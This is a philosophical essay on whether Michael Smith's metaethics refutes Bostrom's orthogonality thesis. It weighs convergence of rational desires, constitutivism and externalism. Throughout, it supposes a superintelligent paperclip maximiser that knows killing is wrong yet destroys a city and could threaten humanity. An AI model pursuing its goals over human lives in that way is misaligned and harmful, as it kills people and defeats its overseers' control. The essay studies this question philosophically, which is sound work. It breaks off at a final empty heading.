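# Michael Smith's theory of rational desire and the orthogonality thesis

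## Smith's theory of rightness and the argument against the orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence, meaning a machine far cleverer than any human being, could want almost anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the thesis its standard form in 2012, as part of a case for taking the dangers of superintelligence seriously. In 1994, Michael Smith, a moral philosopher at Princeton, had published *The Moral Problem*, a book about what moral judgements are and how they move people to act. Smith held that right acts are those that fully rational agents would want done, and that fully rational agents would all want the same things. If enough intelligence makes an agent fully rational, a superintelligence would want what is right, and Bostrom's thesis is false.

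### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the orthogonality thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." An agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi forever, and filling the future with paperclips. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

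Bostrom allows some minor exceptions. A system with very low intelligence might lack the memory to hold complicated motives. An agent may also need a certain amount of processing power to count as having goals at all, because its goals have to be connected to its decisions. And an intelligent system that can rewrite itself, and urgently wants to be stupid, might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns logical possibility, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose.

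Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) leaves the thesis as it was, and Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* gives the same wording for both texts. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares the two passages and finds that Bostrom stopped calling the exceptions "weak" but otherwise changed little. It objects that the exceptions, taken strictly, already defeat the thesis. That seems too quick, since the words "more or less" allow for them, and none of them would stop a superintelligence from wanting paperclips. Danaher drew a more interesting lesson in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). If very stupid agents cannot have some goals, perhaps very intelligent agents cannot have others. Smith's theory offers a reason why this might be so.

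### The problem in *The Moral Problem*

Suppose someone judges it right to return a lost wallet. She seems to be expressing a belief about a matter of fact, and she could be mistaken. Her judgement also seems to bear on what she will do. If she said that returning the wallet was right but had no motivation at all to return it, we would wonder whether she meant what she said. Internalism is the claim that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected, and externalism is the denial of that claim.

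A third claim creates the problem. This is the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, according to which action requires two distinct states, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The finder wants the owner to have the wallet back and believes that posting it will achieve this. Without the desire, the belief would not lead her to post it.

Smith had already set out the clash in his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). If moral judgements are beliefs and necessarily bring motivation with them, then there are beliefs that nobody can hold without having certain desires, because motivation consists partly of desire. But if beliefs and desires are distinct states, it ought to be possible to hold any belief while lacking any given desire. At least one of these claims apparently has to be given up. Some philosophers conclude that moral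 judgements express attitudes and are not beliefs. Externalists reject the necessary connection with motivation, and opponents of Hume hold that certain beliefs can move us on their own.

Smith wanted to keep all three claims, but he softened internalism because people are weak-willed, and a judgement can fail to motivate a person when something has gone wrong with her. According to his version, the practicality requirement, anyone who judges that it is right for her to do something in certain circumstances either has some motivation to do it there or is practically irrational. The motivation need not outweigh others. David Brink objected in 1997 that this softening removes the puzzle by itself, since a connection that holds only in rational people does not contradict Hume, but Smith disagreed. Star, in the encyclopedia entry *Smith, Michael*, thinks the project has value even if Brink is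 right, because Smith also tries to explain how the three claims fit together. That requires explaining why a rational person should come to want something because of a belief about what is right.

### What a fully rational agent would want

The explanation starts from two senses of the word "reason". A motivating reason is the desire and belief that cause an act, while a normative reason is a consideration that justifies it. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith gives the example of a cat that meows at the door in the morning because it is hungry and wants food. The cat has a motivating reason but is too simple a creature to have a normative one. Human beings can have both, but what motivates an act may not justify it, as when someone perversely does a thing because there is reason not to do it.

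Smith explains what makes a consideration justify an act in terms of the desires the agent would have if she were fully rational, meaning that her beliefs and desires were open to no reasoned criticism. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) restates the conditions for full rationality. The agent's beliefs about means must contain neither ignorance nor error, so a person who reasons carefully from misleading evidence falls short of Smith's standard, even though she is not irrational in the ordinary sense. The agent's desires for means must also match the strength of her desires for ends and her confidence that the means will work.

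So far this resembles a perfect form of Bostrom's instrumental rationality. Smith goes further because he thinks that intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, are also open to criticism. They should be suitably general and form a set that is as coherent and unified as possible. He also adopts a test from the philosopher Bernard Williams, on which someone is open to criticism if she would want a state of affairs on vividly imagining it but does not in fact want it. Smith models these requirements on the way people revise moral principles. When a principle clashes with a firm judgement about a case, they adjust one or the other until the two fit, which is called reflective equilibrium. Smith thinks that at least some intrinsic desires are under the same pressure to be revised until they fit.

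Suppose the finder believes that she would want herself to return the wallet if her desires were fully coherent, but she has no desire to return it. Her mind would be more coherent if she had that desire. Rational creatures have some capacity to make their minds more coherent, and when the finder exercises it, she comes to want what she believes she would want. Smith writes that "our being rational does all of the explaining," so she needs no further desire, such as a desire to be rational, to bring this about.

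The practicality requirement follows, because to judge an act right is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it, and so that one's fully rational self would want one to do it. A person who believes this but has no desire to do the act is practically irrational. Belief and desire are still distinct states, as Hume's theory requires, because the irrational person has the belief without the desire.

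Not everyone accepts this step. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects both the practicality requirement and the account of reasons behind it. Smith has defended the step by comparing desires with beliefs. Suppose someone believes one thing, and also believes that the most coherent set of beliefs containing it would contain a second. If she does not believe the second, she fails by the standards of reason, and Smith thinks the person who lacks the desire fails in the same way. The comparison helps, but it assumes that desires are subject to standards of coherence in the way that beliefs are, which a thorough follower of Hume would deny. One could also doubt that being less coherent than one might be is enough to make someone irrational.

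Smith treats the fully rational self as an adviser, whose guidance is what it would want the actual person to do, with all her failings. A model's guidance would instead be what it would do itself. He illustrates the difference with a man who cares only about maximizing his pleasure and minimizing his pain. In the long run an apple would bring this man more pleasure than the chocolate in front of him, so his fully rational self, in his place, would eat the apple. But the actual man finds the chocolate so tempting that he could choose the apple only by a painful effort of self-control. If the ideal self were a model, he would have most reason to eat the apple however much the effort hurt. An adviser would also count that pain, and if it were bad enough, would no longer want him to make the effort. Smith's example comes from 2024, but his 1994 theory already treated the ideal self as an adviser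 rather than a model.

What is right then depends on what this adviser would want done. A fully rational agent might want many things that have nothing to do with morality, so Smith limited which desires determine what is morally right. These are, roughly, desires that people flourish or that they receive equal concern and respect.

### Why every possible agent has to agree

The conditions on desire don't obviously prevent two people from ending up with different desires. One might care above all about pleasure and the other about knowledge, and both sets of desires could be general, coherent and unified. Williams accepted this, holding that what a person has reason to do depends in part on the desires she started with. Smith thought that such reasons would be "too arbitrary" to justify anything. They would also lead to relativism, since an act could be right relative to one person's idealised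 desires and wrong relative to another's. He therefore required that all fully rational agents converge on the same desires.

Smith's theory requires convergence among all possible beings whose desires are immune to reasoned criticism, not just among human beings. To show why, Smith asks us to imagine that everyone who actually exists wants only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. If their agreement were enough, the moral facts would depend on an accident, because they could all have happened to want something else. Extending the requirement to all possible beings removes this dependence, and it also means that a theory about ordinary moral judgement applies to machines. Bostrom's thesis is also about all possible agents, so the two views make competing claims about the same agents.

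On Smith's theory, there are normative reasons only if fully rational agents would converge in their desires, and whether they would is a separate question. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) quotes Smith claiming in *The Moral Problem* both that the truth of claims about normative reasons requires convergence and that we can "have some confidence" that convergence would occur. Sobel thought that Smith had justified neither claim. Someone who accepts that normative reasons require convergence but denies that it would occur has to conclude that nobody has any normative reasons and that nothing is right or wrong. By 2024, Smith had withdrawn his 1994 argument for convergence.

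Bostrom also uses the word "convergence", but his "instrumental convergence" is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as staying in existence. Smith's convergence concerns the final goals themselves.

### The argument in three premises

Put together with a claim about intelligence, Smith's theory yields an argument against Bostrom:

1. An act is right if fully rational agents would want it done in the circumstances (the analysis premise).
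2. All possible fully rational agents would have the same desires about what is to be done (the convergence premise).
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent would be, or would become, fully rational in Smith's sense (the intelligence premise).
4. So sufficiently intelligent agents would all want, or come to want, the same things done, and those things would be right. The orthogonality thesis is false.

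The convergence and intelligence premises alone contradict Bostrom's thesis. The makers of one superintelligent machine might intend it to want paperclips, and the makers of another might intend it to want justice. By the intelligence premise, both machines are fully rational, so by the convergence premise, they have the same desires about what is to be done. Above a certain level of intelligence, then, only one set of final goals is possible, whereas Bostrom's thesis allows nearly any. This exception is too large for the thesis's qualifier "more or less" to cover.

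The argument so far does not depend on rightness. The analysis premise adds only that whatever such agents agree on is right. Without it, they might agree on something pointless or dreadful, and Bostrom would still be wrong. Danaher saw that it matters what they agree on. He suggested that if highly intelligent agents converged on moral beliefs, their friendliness might be guaranteed, but if they converged on nihilism, the view that nothing matters, "all bets are off". Smith's account of rightness is therefore unnecessary for refuting the orthogonality thesis, but anyone who hopes to be reassured by the refutation needs it.

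The intelligence premise also has a stronger and a weaker reading. On the stronger reading, a sufficiently intelligent agent must already be fully rational, so a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be impossible. On the weaker reading, intelligence only leads an agent towards full rationality over time, so the paperclip maximiser could exist for a while, rather like Bostrom's clever machine that wants to be stupid. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would then survive as a claim about what is possible, though we could infer less from it about how such machines would behave in the long run.

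### Bostrom's citation of Smith

Bostrom's paper cites Smith in support of the orthogonality thesis. After stating the thesis, Bostrom considers the objection that great intelligence might bring certain beliefs with it, and that these beliefs would necessarily produce certain motivations. He notes that the Humean theory would block this objection, because it holds that beliefs don't necessarily produce motivations. A footnote lists recent defenders of the theory, starting with Smith, for a 1987 paper.

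The citation is accurate. Smith defended the Humean theory in that paper and still defends it. But he separates the question of which states of mind produce action from the question of whether a desire can be rationally criticized, which is easily confused with it. He agrees with Hume that action requires both a desire and a belief, but he rejects Hume's view that desires cannot be rationally criticized.

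The Humean theory alone therefore does not answer an argument built on Smith. Smith can grant that no belief moves a superintelligence without a desire. He claims that a superintelligence would be irrational if it believed its fully rational self would want humanity spared but did not want this itself. Since Smith allows that irrational agents are possible, the argument needs a reason to think a superintelligence would not be one, and only the intelligence premise can provide it. Bostrom has other replies that do not depend on Hume and that target this premise.

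### Who has made the argument

No critic of Bostrom appears to have built this case on Smith by name, so the three-premise argument is best read as a reconstruction. Arguments of this general form are common. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The Most Important Question* (2019) raises the objection that any sufficiently rational agent would come to the same conclusions about values. Danaher set out a version in numbered steps: more intelligence means more accurate beliefs, including moral ones; accurate moral beliefs motivate; and they rule out certain goals. He found the claim about motivation the weakest step, for Humean reasons, but he also thought Bostrom set aside richer conceptions of rationality too quickly.

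Dung finds another version in a 2018 paper by Olle Häggström. If there are objective moral truths (moral realism), if they can be known, and if moral judgement necessarily motivates (internalism), then a superintelligence would know what is right and would have a motive to do it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström is highly sceptical of moral realism and describes the assumptions as highly contested. Still, two of them have substantial support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism.

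Smith's theory would explain what the moral truths are and why knowing them should move anyone, which this argument does not. But the practicality requirement guarantees motivation only in practically rational agents, so a defender of the argument who relies on the theory has to show that a superintelligence would be both well informed and practically rational.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, is probably the critic closest to Smith. He argues that any complicated final goal is too intricate for programmers to write down in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn it by looking for coherence among its beliefs and possible goals. Such a machine could copy and alter itself freely, and would find no sharp line between its own future selves and other agents, or between its own goals and those of its makers. Making all these goals cohere would be very like doing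 ethics. Petersen cites Smith only once, in a footnote, for a 2009 paper on a different question, and does not use the argument for convergence. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because his argument would not apply to a machine with a simple goal, fully specified at the start, which would have nothing to learn. The convergence premise would still apply to that machine if it were fully rational, because it covers every fully rational agent, whatever goal the agent began with.

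## Would fully rational agents want the same things?

A single fully rational agent whose desires differed from the rest would refute the convergence premise. Smith's account of rationality relies on a procedure in which people correct their beliefs and make their desires more coherent, so he had to argue that everyone who carried it out would end up wanting the same things. He could have made the premise true by definition, for example by counting nobody as rational who didn't want less suffering in the world, but then it would not have been a claim about where reasoning leads.

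### Smith's reasons for optimism

In 1994 Smith based his argument on beliefs about value. Rational people tend to want what they believe to be desirable, so if moral argument made their beliefs converge, their desires would converge too. Smith expected people to get better at such argument as the influence of religion declined and critical thinking improved. On this view, ideal reasoners would eventually agree about what is desirable and would all want it.

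Smith's evidence was that moral argument already tends to produce agreement. As Sobel quotes him, the best explanation is that people are converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", which they can discover by reflection alone. Smith added that argument had helped to settle old disputes that once looked as deadlocked as today's.

Sobel replied that people often reached this agreement through bad logic or false claims, or because one side was in no position to object. The two sides also usually shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. Smith needed cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree, and he offered none. He also accepted Derek Parfit's view that belief in God had held back moral reasoning. But much past moral agreement rested on religious authority, so on Smith's own view it is poor evidence of what ideal reasoners would think.

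Sobel also worked out how much agreement Smith's theory requires. Smith accounts for differences in taste by treating a person's preferences as part of their circumstances. If one person prefers beer and another wine, both can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar. Ideals are harder to treat this way. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants himself not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Fully rational agents would therefore have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ones that have little to do with morality. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would hold paperclips as an ideal in Gibbard's sense, because it would want them made even in a future where it had lost interest in them.

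### Agents who start too far apart

Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, grants that learning the facts can change what a person wants for its own sake. Someone who loves dangerous sports might discover that they frighten his family and, because he also cares about his family, try to lose the desire. In the same way, two people who want only their friends to flourish might find no relevant difference between friends and strangers, and come to want everyone to flourish. But someone who wants, for its own sake, that other people suffer and die may have no other desire that would lead him, on reflection, to change this one. Hubin sees no reason to think that such a person would come to agree with the other two. Perhaps no human being is like this, but then any agreement would come from a lucky fact about human nature and not from reasoning.

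Reflection might even make people's desires less alike. Hubin imagines two people who disagree slightly about how progressive income tax should be. As they make their views more coherent, one might become a radical egalitarian and the other a supporter of laissez-faire. He also thinks that the same desires could often be made coherent in two equally good ways, just as different theories can fit the same observations. This objection is especially damaging because it doesn't depend on strange or wicked agents. Two copies of a machine could start with identical desires, make no mistakes, and still end up with different final goals.

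Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, gives a more vivid example, the Daleks, who are the alien villains of the BBC series *Doctor Who*. They care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone who is not a Dalek. They pursue these ends ingeniously, and Lenman calls them "as rational as can be".

It is hard to say what rational error a Dalek makes. We can suppose that all its beliefs about means are true and that it wants each means as much as it should, given its ends. When it vividly imagines a universe without other species, it likes what it imagines, so it passes the test that Smith took from Williams. Its desires are general and probably more unified than those of a human torn between family, work and the needs of strangers. One might object that it draws an arbitrary line between Daleks and everyone else, but the Dalek will presumably think that this line matters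 a great deal, and we could imagine an alien that drew no such line because it wanted all life to end, including its own.

Lenman thinks any rationalist faces a dilemma. If rationality requires little more than consistency, it gives a Dalek no reason to change. If it requires more, the Dalek may well count as irrational, but only because we have built some of our morality into the word "rational". In *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons* (1999), Smith answered that Lenman's criticisms miss their target and that the anti-rationalism behind them is implausible. In Smith's defence, Lenman mostly describes the Daleks as good at chess, logic and planning, which falls short of full rationality in Smith's sense. A Dalek that reflected on its desires for long enough might change them. But someone who believes this should be able to say which step in its reflection would change them, and Smith's conditions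 of generality and coherence don't seem to supply one.

Lenman adds that if humans and Daleks could settle their differences by argument, nobody could guarantee that the Daleks would lose, because all fully rational agents might want what Daleks want.

### Shinger and Shcanlon

By 2024, Smith had come to think that his argument fails even for two excellent moral philosophers. He imagines a pair called Shinger and Shcanlon, after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each tries to bring all his beliefs and desires into reflective equilibrium, considers the other's premises carefully, and finds grounds for rejecting them that satisfy him. Shinger ends up with the beliefs and desires of a utilitarian, who wants the best overall outcome for everyone affected. Shcanlon ends up as a contractualist, who thinks that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

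If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of these two is not ideal. Both reason well from their premises, so the fault would have to lie in the premises, and we would need to say which premises are credible. The obvious answer is those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable. But on Smith's theory, what is desirable is whatever ideal reasoners would all want, so we would have to know what is desirable to identify the ideal reasoners, and vice versa.

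Smith saw this difficulty in 1994 and tried to exclude reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not say what these faults are without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would have. Shinger is not arrogant merely because he rejects Shcanlon's premises after careful thought. He would be arrogant if those premises deserved to be accepted, but whether they do is the point in dispute.

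Smith calls his attempt to show that anything is desirable "a failure", and he is not surprised that some readers of his 1994 arguments have concluded that nothing is right or wrong. The case of Shinger and Shcanlon undermines Smith's support for the convergence premise, but it does not prove that ideal reasoners would disagree, since one of the two might be making a mistake that nobody can yet identify. Hubin's point about equally coherent sets of desires gives us some positive reason to doubt the premise.

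### Better and worse agents

Smith now defends a smaller convergence. He argues that certain reasons follow from what it is to be an agent, a view known as constitutivism, whereas he used to begin with people's moral convictions.

In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) borrows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar reliably steals things without getting caught, but pebbles have no such standard. The standard need not be moral, as the burglar shows. Smith thinks that agents also come with a standard. An agent forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to get what it wants, so we can rank agents by how well they do this. Sharks, magpies and perhaps some insects are agents, but they rank low.

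Smith calls the highest-ranked agent an ideal agent. It robustly does what it has normative reason to do, meaning that it would still do so if its circumstances were somewhat different. Smith uses this idea to compare theories of what agents have reason to do. If two theories are equally simple and explanatory, we should prefer the one on which ideal agents are more robust.

On the Humean theory of normative reasons, an agent's reasons depend on whatever desires it happens to start with. The Humean's ideal agent has coherent desires and knows everything relevant about the means to satisfying them. Smith adds self-control, since an agent that can resist temptation does what it has reason to do more robustly than one that can't. He doesn't think self-control is mysterious. A person would have a kind of self-control if he pinched himself whenever he was about to act irrationally and the pain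 brought him to his senses.

This agent is still fragile, because its later self may not want what it wants now. In 2013 Smith described someone who wants something to be true in the future, whatever she will want by then, and who lays traps for her future self to ensure it. Other agents may also deceive or obstruct the Humean's ideal agent. It is safe from them only if they happen to want compatible things, are weak enough for it to dominate, or are too far away to affect it. If its luck changed, it would fail to do what it has most reason to do.

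A Humean could stipulate that ideal agents have desires that prevent these conflicts. But he would have to add that an agent without those desires isn't open to criticism, because he thinks no particular intrinsic desire is rationally required. Smith finds this paradoxical, since the agent needs the desires to be ideal. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) calls it a contradiction to say that ideal agents may have any intrinsic desires and also that they must have certain ones.

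Smith therefore holds that lacking these desires is a fault in an agent. An ideal agent wants everyone to have the capacities that agents need, which Smith calls a desire to help, for short. It also wants not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, unless that use would itself be interference. It lives among other ideal agents with the same two desires. If one of them lost the desire not to interfere, it would still have a reason not to interfere and could use its self-control to act on that reason, so each of them is more secure than the Humean's ideal agent.

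The trouble over Singer and Scanlon doesn't arise here, because the argument doesn't use either man's moral convictions as a premise. They can still argue about how to balance helping against not interfering, but Smith thinks they should start from these two reasons rather than from the moral claims each is most confident in.

### A more limited convergence

Smith describes this convergence as "more limited" than the one he argued for in 1994. Ideal agents share two intrinsic desires, but their other desires can differ in any way. He now accepts that these other desires give people reasons even though they are arbitrary. He has come to agree with Sobel, who had argued that liking chocolate ice cream better than vanilla is enough to give a person a reason to choose it.

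An ideal agent could therefore love paperclips for their own sake and spend its life making them, but it could not kill people to get more metal. How much else it would have to give up depends on the version of the theory. In the 2013 version, the desires to help and not to interfere are "dominant" and override anything else the agent happens to want. In the 2025 version, the agent has to weigh them against its own projects, which sometimes take priority. Smith admits that the weights are vague, as is the line between interfering with someone and merely bothering them. He suggests that we judge by what would most resemble a world in which everyone is ideal, and that social rules may have to settle the rest. The agent clearly could not exterminate humanity, but it is less clear how much of the world's land it could cover with paperclip factories.

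On this view, the convergence premise as originally stated is false, since ideal agents need not have the same desires about everything that is to be done. They would still all have at least these two. That would count against the orthogonality thesis if every superintelligence were an ideal agent, because no such agent could want paperclips whatever the consequences. But something can rank low as an agent and still be one. A shark acts on its desires without having any normative reasons, and a machine with no concern for anyone else could be formidable without being ideal. Only the intelligence premise could rule out such a machine.

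### Does robustness require concern for others?

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, attacked the earlier versions of this argument. Lindeman (2019), in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, sets out his main objections and answers several of them, but she is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

According to Bukoski, Smith uses "ideal agent" in two senses. Smith's older theory derives our reasons from what we would want if we were fully rational, whereas his new argument is about what the best specimens of agency want, and the two might differ. Lindeman replies that a fully rational adviser must not owe its true beliefs to luck, so it needs both full information and desires that stop it from sabotaging its own thinking. This seems right about an agent's own thinking, but it does not yet show that the adviser must care about anyone else's.

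Bukoski also asks why a good agent should keep itself in working order indefinitely, when a good missile destroys itself. Lindeman points out that even a missile has to last until it reaches its target, and she argues that agency has no target. Some activities, such as spending time with friends, can stop but can never be completed. She thinks realizing one's intrinsic desires is like this, so an agent never reaches a point where it no longer needs its capacities. Her examples, such as caring for one's family and being a good neighbour, fit this description well. But a mathematician might want for its own sake to prove one particular theorem, and a machine might want exactly a million paperclips and nothing else. Once the machine had made them, it would be rather like a missile that had hit its target. Lindeman could reply that the standard for agents has to apply whatever they want, but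 then she can't base it on what people's desires are usually like.

The step from oneself to others is the most doubtful. In 2013 Smith argued that a person directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She can influence those of her later self, but she can influence other people's too, and Smith saw no deep difference between the two cases. On this view, if an ideal agent must protect the agency of its later self, it must also protect everyone else's. Bukoski objected that a person's future self obviously differs from a stranger, and that Smith had not shown that the differences are irrelevant. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, takes Smith to mean that it would be arbitrary to care about one agent and not about others who are similar. This would not persuade a Dalek, since it already thinks that the difference between itself and others is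 important.

Lindeman believes that Smith doesn't need the comparison, because agents depend on one another. I might need anyone's help, and I can't know in advance whose, so I am better prepared for the future if I want everyone's capacities to flourish than if I care only about my own. She admits that I will almost certainly never need most people's help, but she thinks that an ideal agent has to be ready for every possibility, however remote.

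The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. If remote possibilities count, so does the possibility that someone I help might later destroy me. Lindeman notices this problem in a footnote and says that Smith must explain it. Until he does, an agent can't tell from robustness alone whether to strengthen others or weaken them. And I am protected from interference by other people's desire not to interfere with me, not by my desire not to interfere with them. Burglars would be more secure if they never robbed one another, but a burglar who robs other burglars and never gets caught is no worse at burglary. Smith answers that an ideal agent needs ideal company, all of whom must have the desire not to interfere. This plausibly describes an ideal community, but it is less clear why an agent in a far from ideal world, where any actual machine would be, is a worse agent if it protects itself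 in some other way.

David Enoch, a long-standing critic of constitutivism, raises a more general worry. In *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails*, as Lindeman quotes him, he asks why we should care about the function of agency at all. Lindeman answers that Smith doesn't have to make anyone care about it, only show that it explains why everyone has certain reasons. That is a fair reply, but it means that even a successful argument might leave a Dalek unmoved.

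Mutual dependence is most persuasive as a reason to care about others when agents are roughly equal in strength. Smith allows that a Humean agent could be safe by dominating everyone else, and replies that it would be in danger if the balance of power were slightly different. But a slight difference would not endanger an agent vastly stronger than all the others. Smith himself rejects Gilbert Harman's theory of morality, which bases obligations on shared intentions to cooperate, partly because it would exempt powerful, selfish people who don't need to cooperate from those obligations. An argument based on mutual dependence seems likely to exempt them too, and a superintelligence could be more powerful than any of them.

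## A superintelligence that knows what is right and does not care

Suppose convergence holds after all, so that every fully rational agent would want the same things done, including keeping people alive. A superintelligence would have to want these things too only if the intelligence premise were also true, meaning that its intelligence made it fully rational.

To test the intelligence premise, imagine a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has read all of moral philosophy. It judges that melting down an inhabited city for its metal would be wrong, and explains why better than any human could, but melts down the city anyway. If such a machine is possible and could go on like this indefinitely, the premise is false on both readings.

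### Intelligent but not fully rational

Bostrom anticipated the objection. He argues that even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and be moved by, an agent could have "impeccable instrumental rationality" but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. Such a machine would be excellent at working out how to make paperclips but would lack whatever makes a fully rational agent care about people.

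Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because he needs only the claim that the man could still be intelligent.

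Smith could agree with Parfit that a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is irrational, but for a different reason. Parfit bases reasons for action on facts about value. In *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, Smith finds Parfit's arguments for this inadequate. His own reason would be that a rational agent's desires are general and unified, and a concern for one's future that excludes every Tuesday is neither. Bostrom can accept all this, since a man can fail to meet Smith's conditions and still plan very well.

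In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, Danaher calls this reply "a dubious definitional game". He thinks anyone very good at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to his future Tuesdays, so what Bostrom calls intelligence would already entail the richer kind of rationality. The objection has some merit. On Monday, Parfit's man would pay to move a painful operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to move it back. He keeps undoing his own plans, which is a defect even by Bostrom's standard. But the paperclip maximiser doesn't have this problem, because it wants the same thing every day.

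The definition of intelligence matters little here. Bostrom defines it as instrumental rationality because that concept is the most relevant for working out what a system would do. If we reserved the word "intelligent" for agents with sensible goals, we would need another word for the machine's ability to outwit us, and the machine would be just as dangerous.

A better reply on Smith's behalf appeals to the capacity for coherence in his theory. A superintelligence must be extremely good at making its beliefs coherent, or it could not predict anything. If the same capacity works on desires, great intelligence might make the machine's desires coherent too.

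Perhaps human beings do have a single capacity of this kind, but it is hard to see why every possible mind must. In classical decision theory, an agent revises its beliefs as evidence comes in, but its utilities, which measure how much it wants each outcome, stay the same. Müller and Cannon (2021), critics of Bostrom, observe in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that some standard models of an ideal machine do not let it revise its goals, though the mathematics does not rule this out. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. That may be a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, but Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, and even a very unlikely machine would be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence makes an agent fully rational.

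### If beliefs could motivate on their own

Bostrom also describes three ways his thesis could be true even if the Humean theory were false and some beliefs could motivate by themselves. Smith accepts the Humean theory, so he is not the intended opponent, but we can ask how far each of the three would also count against an argument built on Smith's views.

An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs make it want. Danaher doubts this because he expects moral beliefs to motivate very strongly if they motivate at all. He suggests in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) that a staunch moral realist would say the same. Smith is closer to Bostrom here, since under his practicality requirement, moral beliefs need only provide some motivation. The machine could want slightly to spare the city and want the paperclips far more. It would presumably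 still not be fully rational, since fully rational agents would care more about the city, so the question is again whether a superintelligence has to be fully rational.

High intelligence also might not bring the relevant beliefs at all. This is a real difficulty for an argument built on Smith, because an agent that never considered what its fully rational self would want would have no such belief to align its desires with. Danaher at first objected that skill at finding means must include skill at forming accurate beliefs. By 2014 he found Bostrom's suggestion more interesting, and compared it to an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes survive, and Plantinga argues that false beliefs might sometimes do this. A machine might likewise get everything it wants without discovering any moral truths. The paperclip maximiser in the example has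 already discovered them, but other superintelligences might never take an interest in them.

Finally, a mind could be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires. Danaher objects that this does little more than restate the orthogonality thesis, because Bostrom just assumes that someone could build such a system to pursue any goal. Smith's theory would not apply to such a mind, since he thinks agents form beliefs and act on them to get what they want. But a system that keeps track of the world and acts to make more paperclips seems to have something close enough to beliefs and desires for the theory to apply.

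### Externalism and moral fetishism

By Smith's standards the paperclip maximiser is irrational, but externalists need not accept that. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, explains their view using the amoralist, whom David Brink brought into the debate. The amoralist sincerely judges that an act is right and does not suffer from weakness of will or anything similar, yet has no motivation to do it. Externalists think that such a person is immoral but not necessarily irrational.

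The most natural defence of the intelligence premise is that a superintelligence would know what is right, and that knowing this would make it want to do it. If externalism is true, this defence fails, because a superintelligence could know what is right without wanting to do it.

Smith argued that externalists cannot give a plausible account of good people. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) retells his example of a voter who has always supported the libertarians until a friend convinces her that voting for the social democrats would be right. If she is good and strong-willed, she will come to want to vote for them. Smith says this is because she is rational. Her old desire to vote libertarian can't explain the change, so Smith thinks an externalist must suppose that she always wanted to do whatever is right, and that she now wants to vote for the social democrats only as a way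 of doing that.

Smith finds this an unattractive picture of a good person. Good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children. A man who wants to save his wife only because he wants to do what is right has, in Bernard Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Smith calls this attitude a moral fetish.

Lillehammer replies that a desire to do what is right can be a useful safeguard. He imagines a woman who is tired of her husband and, for the moment, indifferent to his feelings. At a party she meets someone charming and is tempted to have an affair, but she thinks it would be wrong, and her desire to do what is right stops her. It would be odd to call that desire a fetish. Lillehammer also points out that externalists can accept that moral beliefs often produce direct concern for other people. They deny only that someone must be irrational when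 this doesn't happen. Bosco describes a similar model by James Dreier, in which a good person wants to be someone who wants what is right, and this desire produces direct concerns that no longer depend on it.

These replies seem good enough to keep externalism defensible. If they are right, the voter has a desire or disposition, separate from her ability to reason, that the paperclip maximiser could lack. Even if Smith's argument succeeded, we could infer little about the machine from it, because it concerns people who are already good and strong-willed.

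### Irrational, or not really judging

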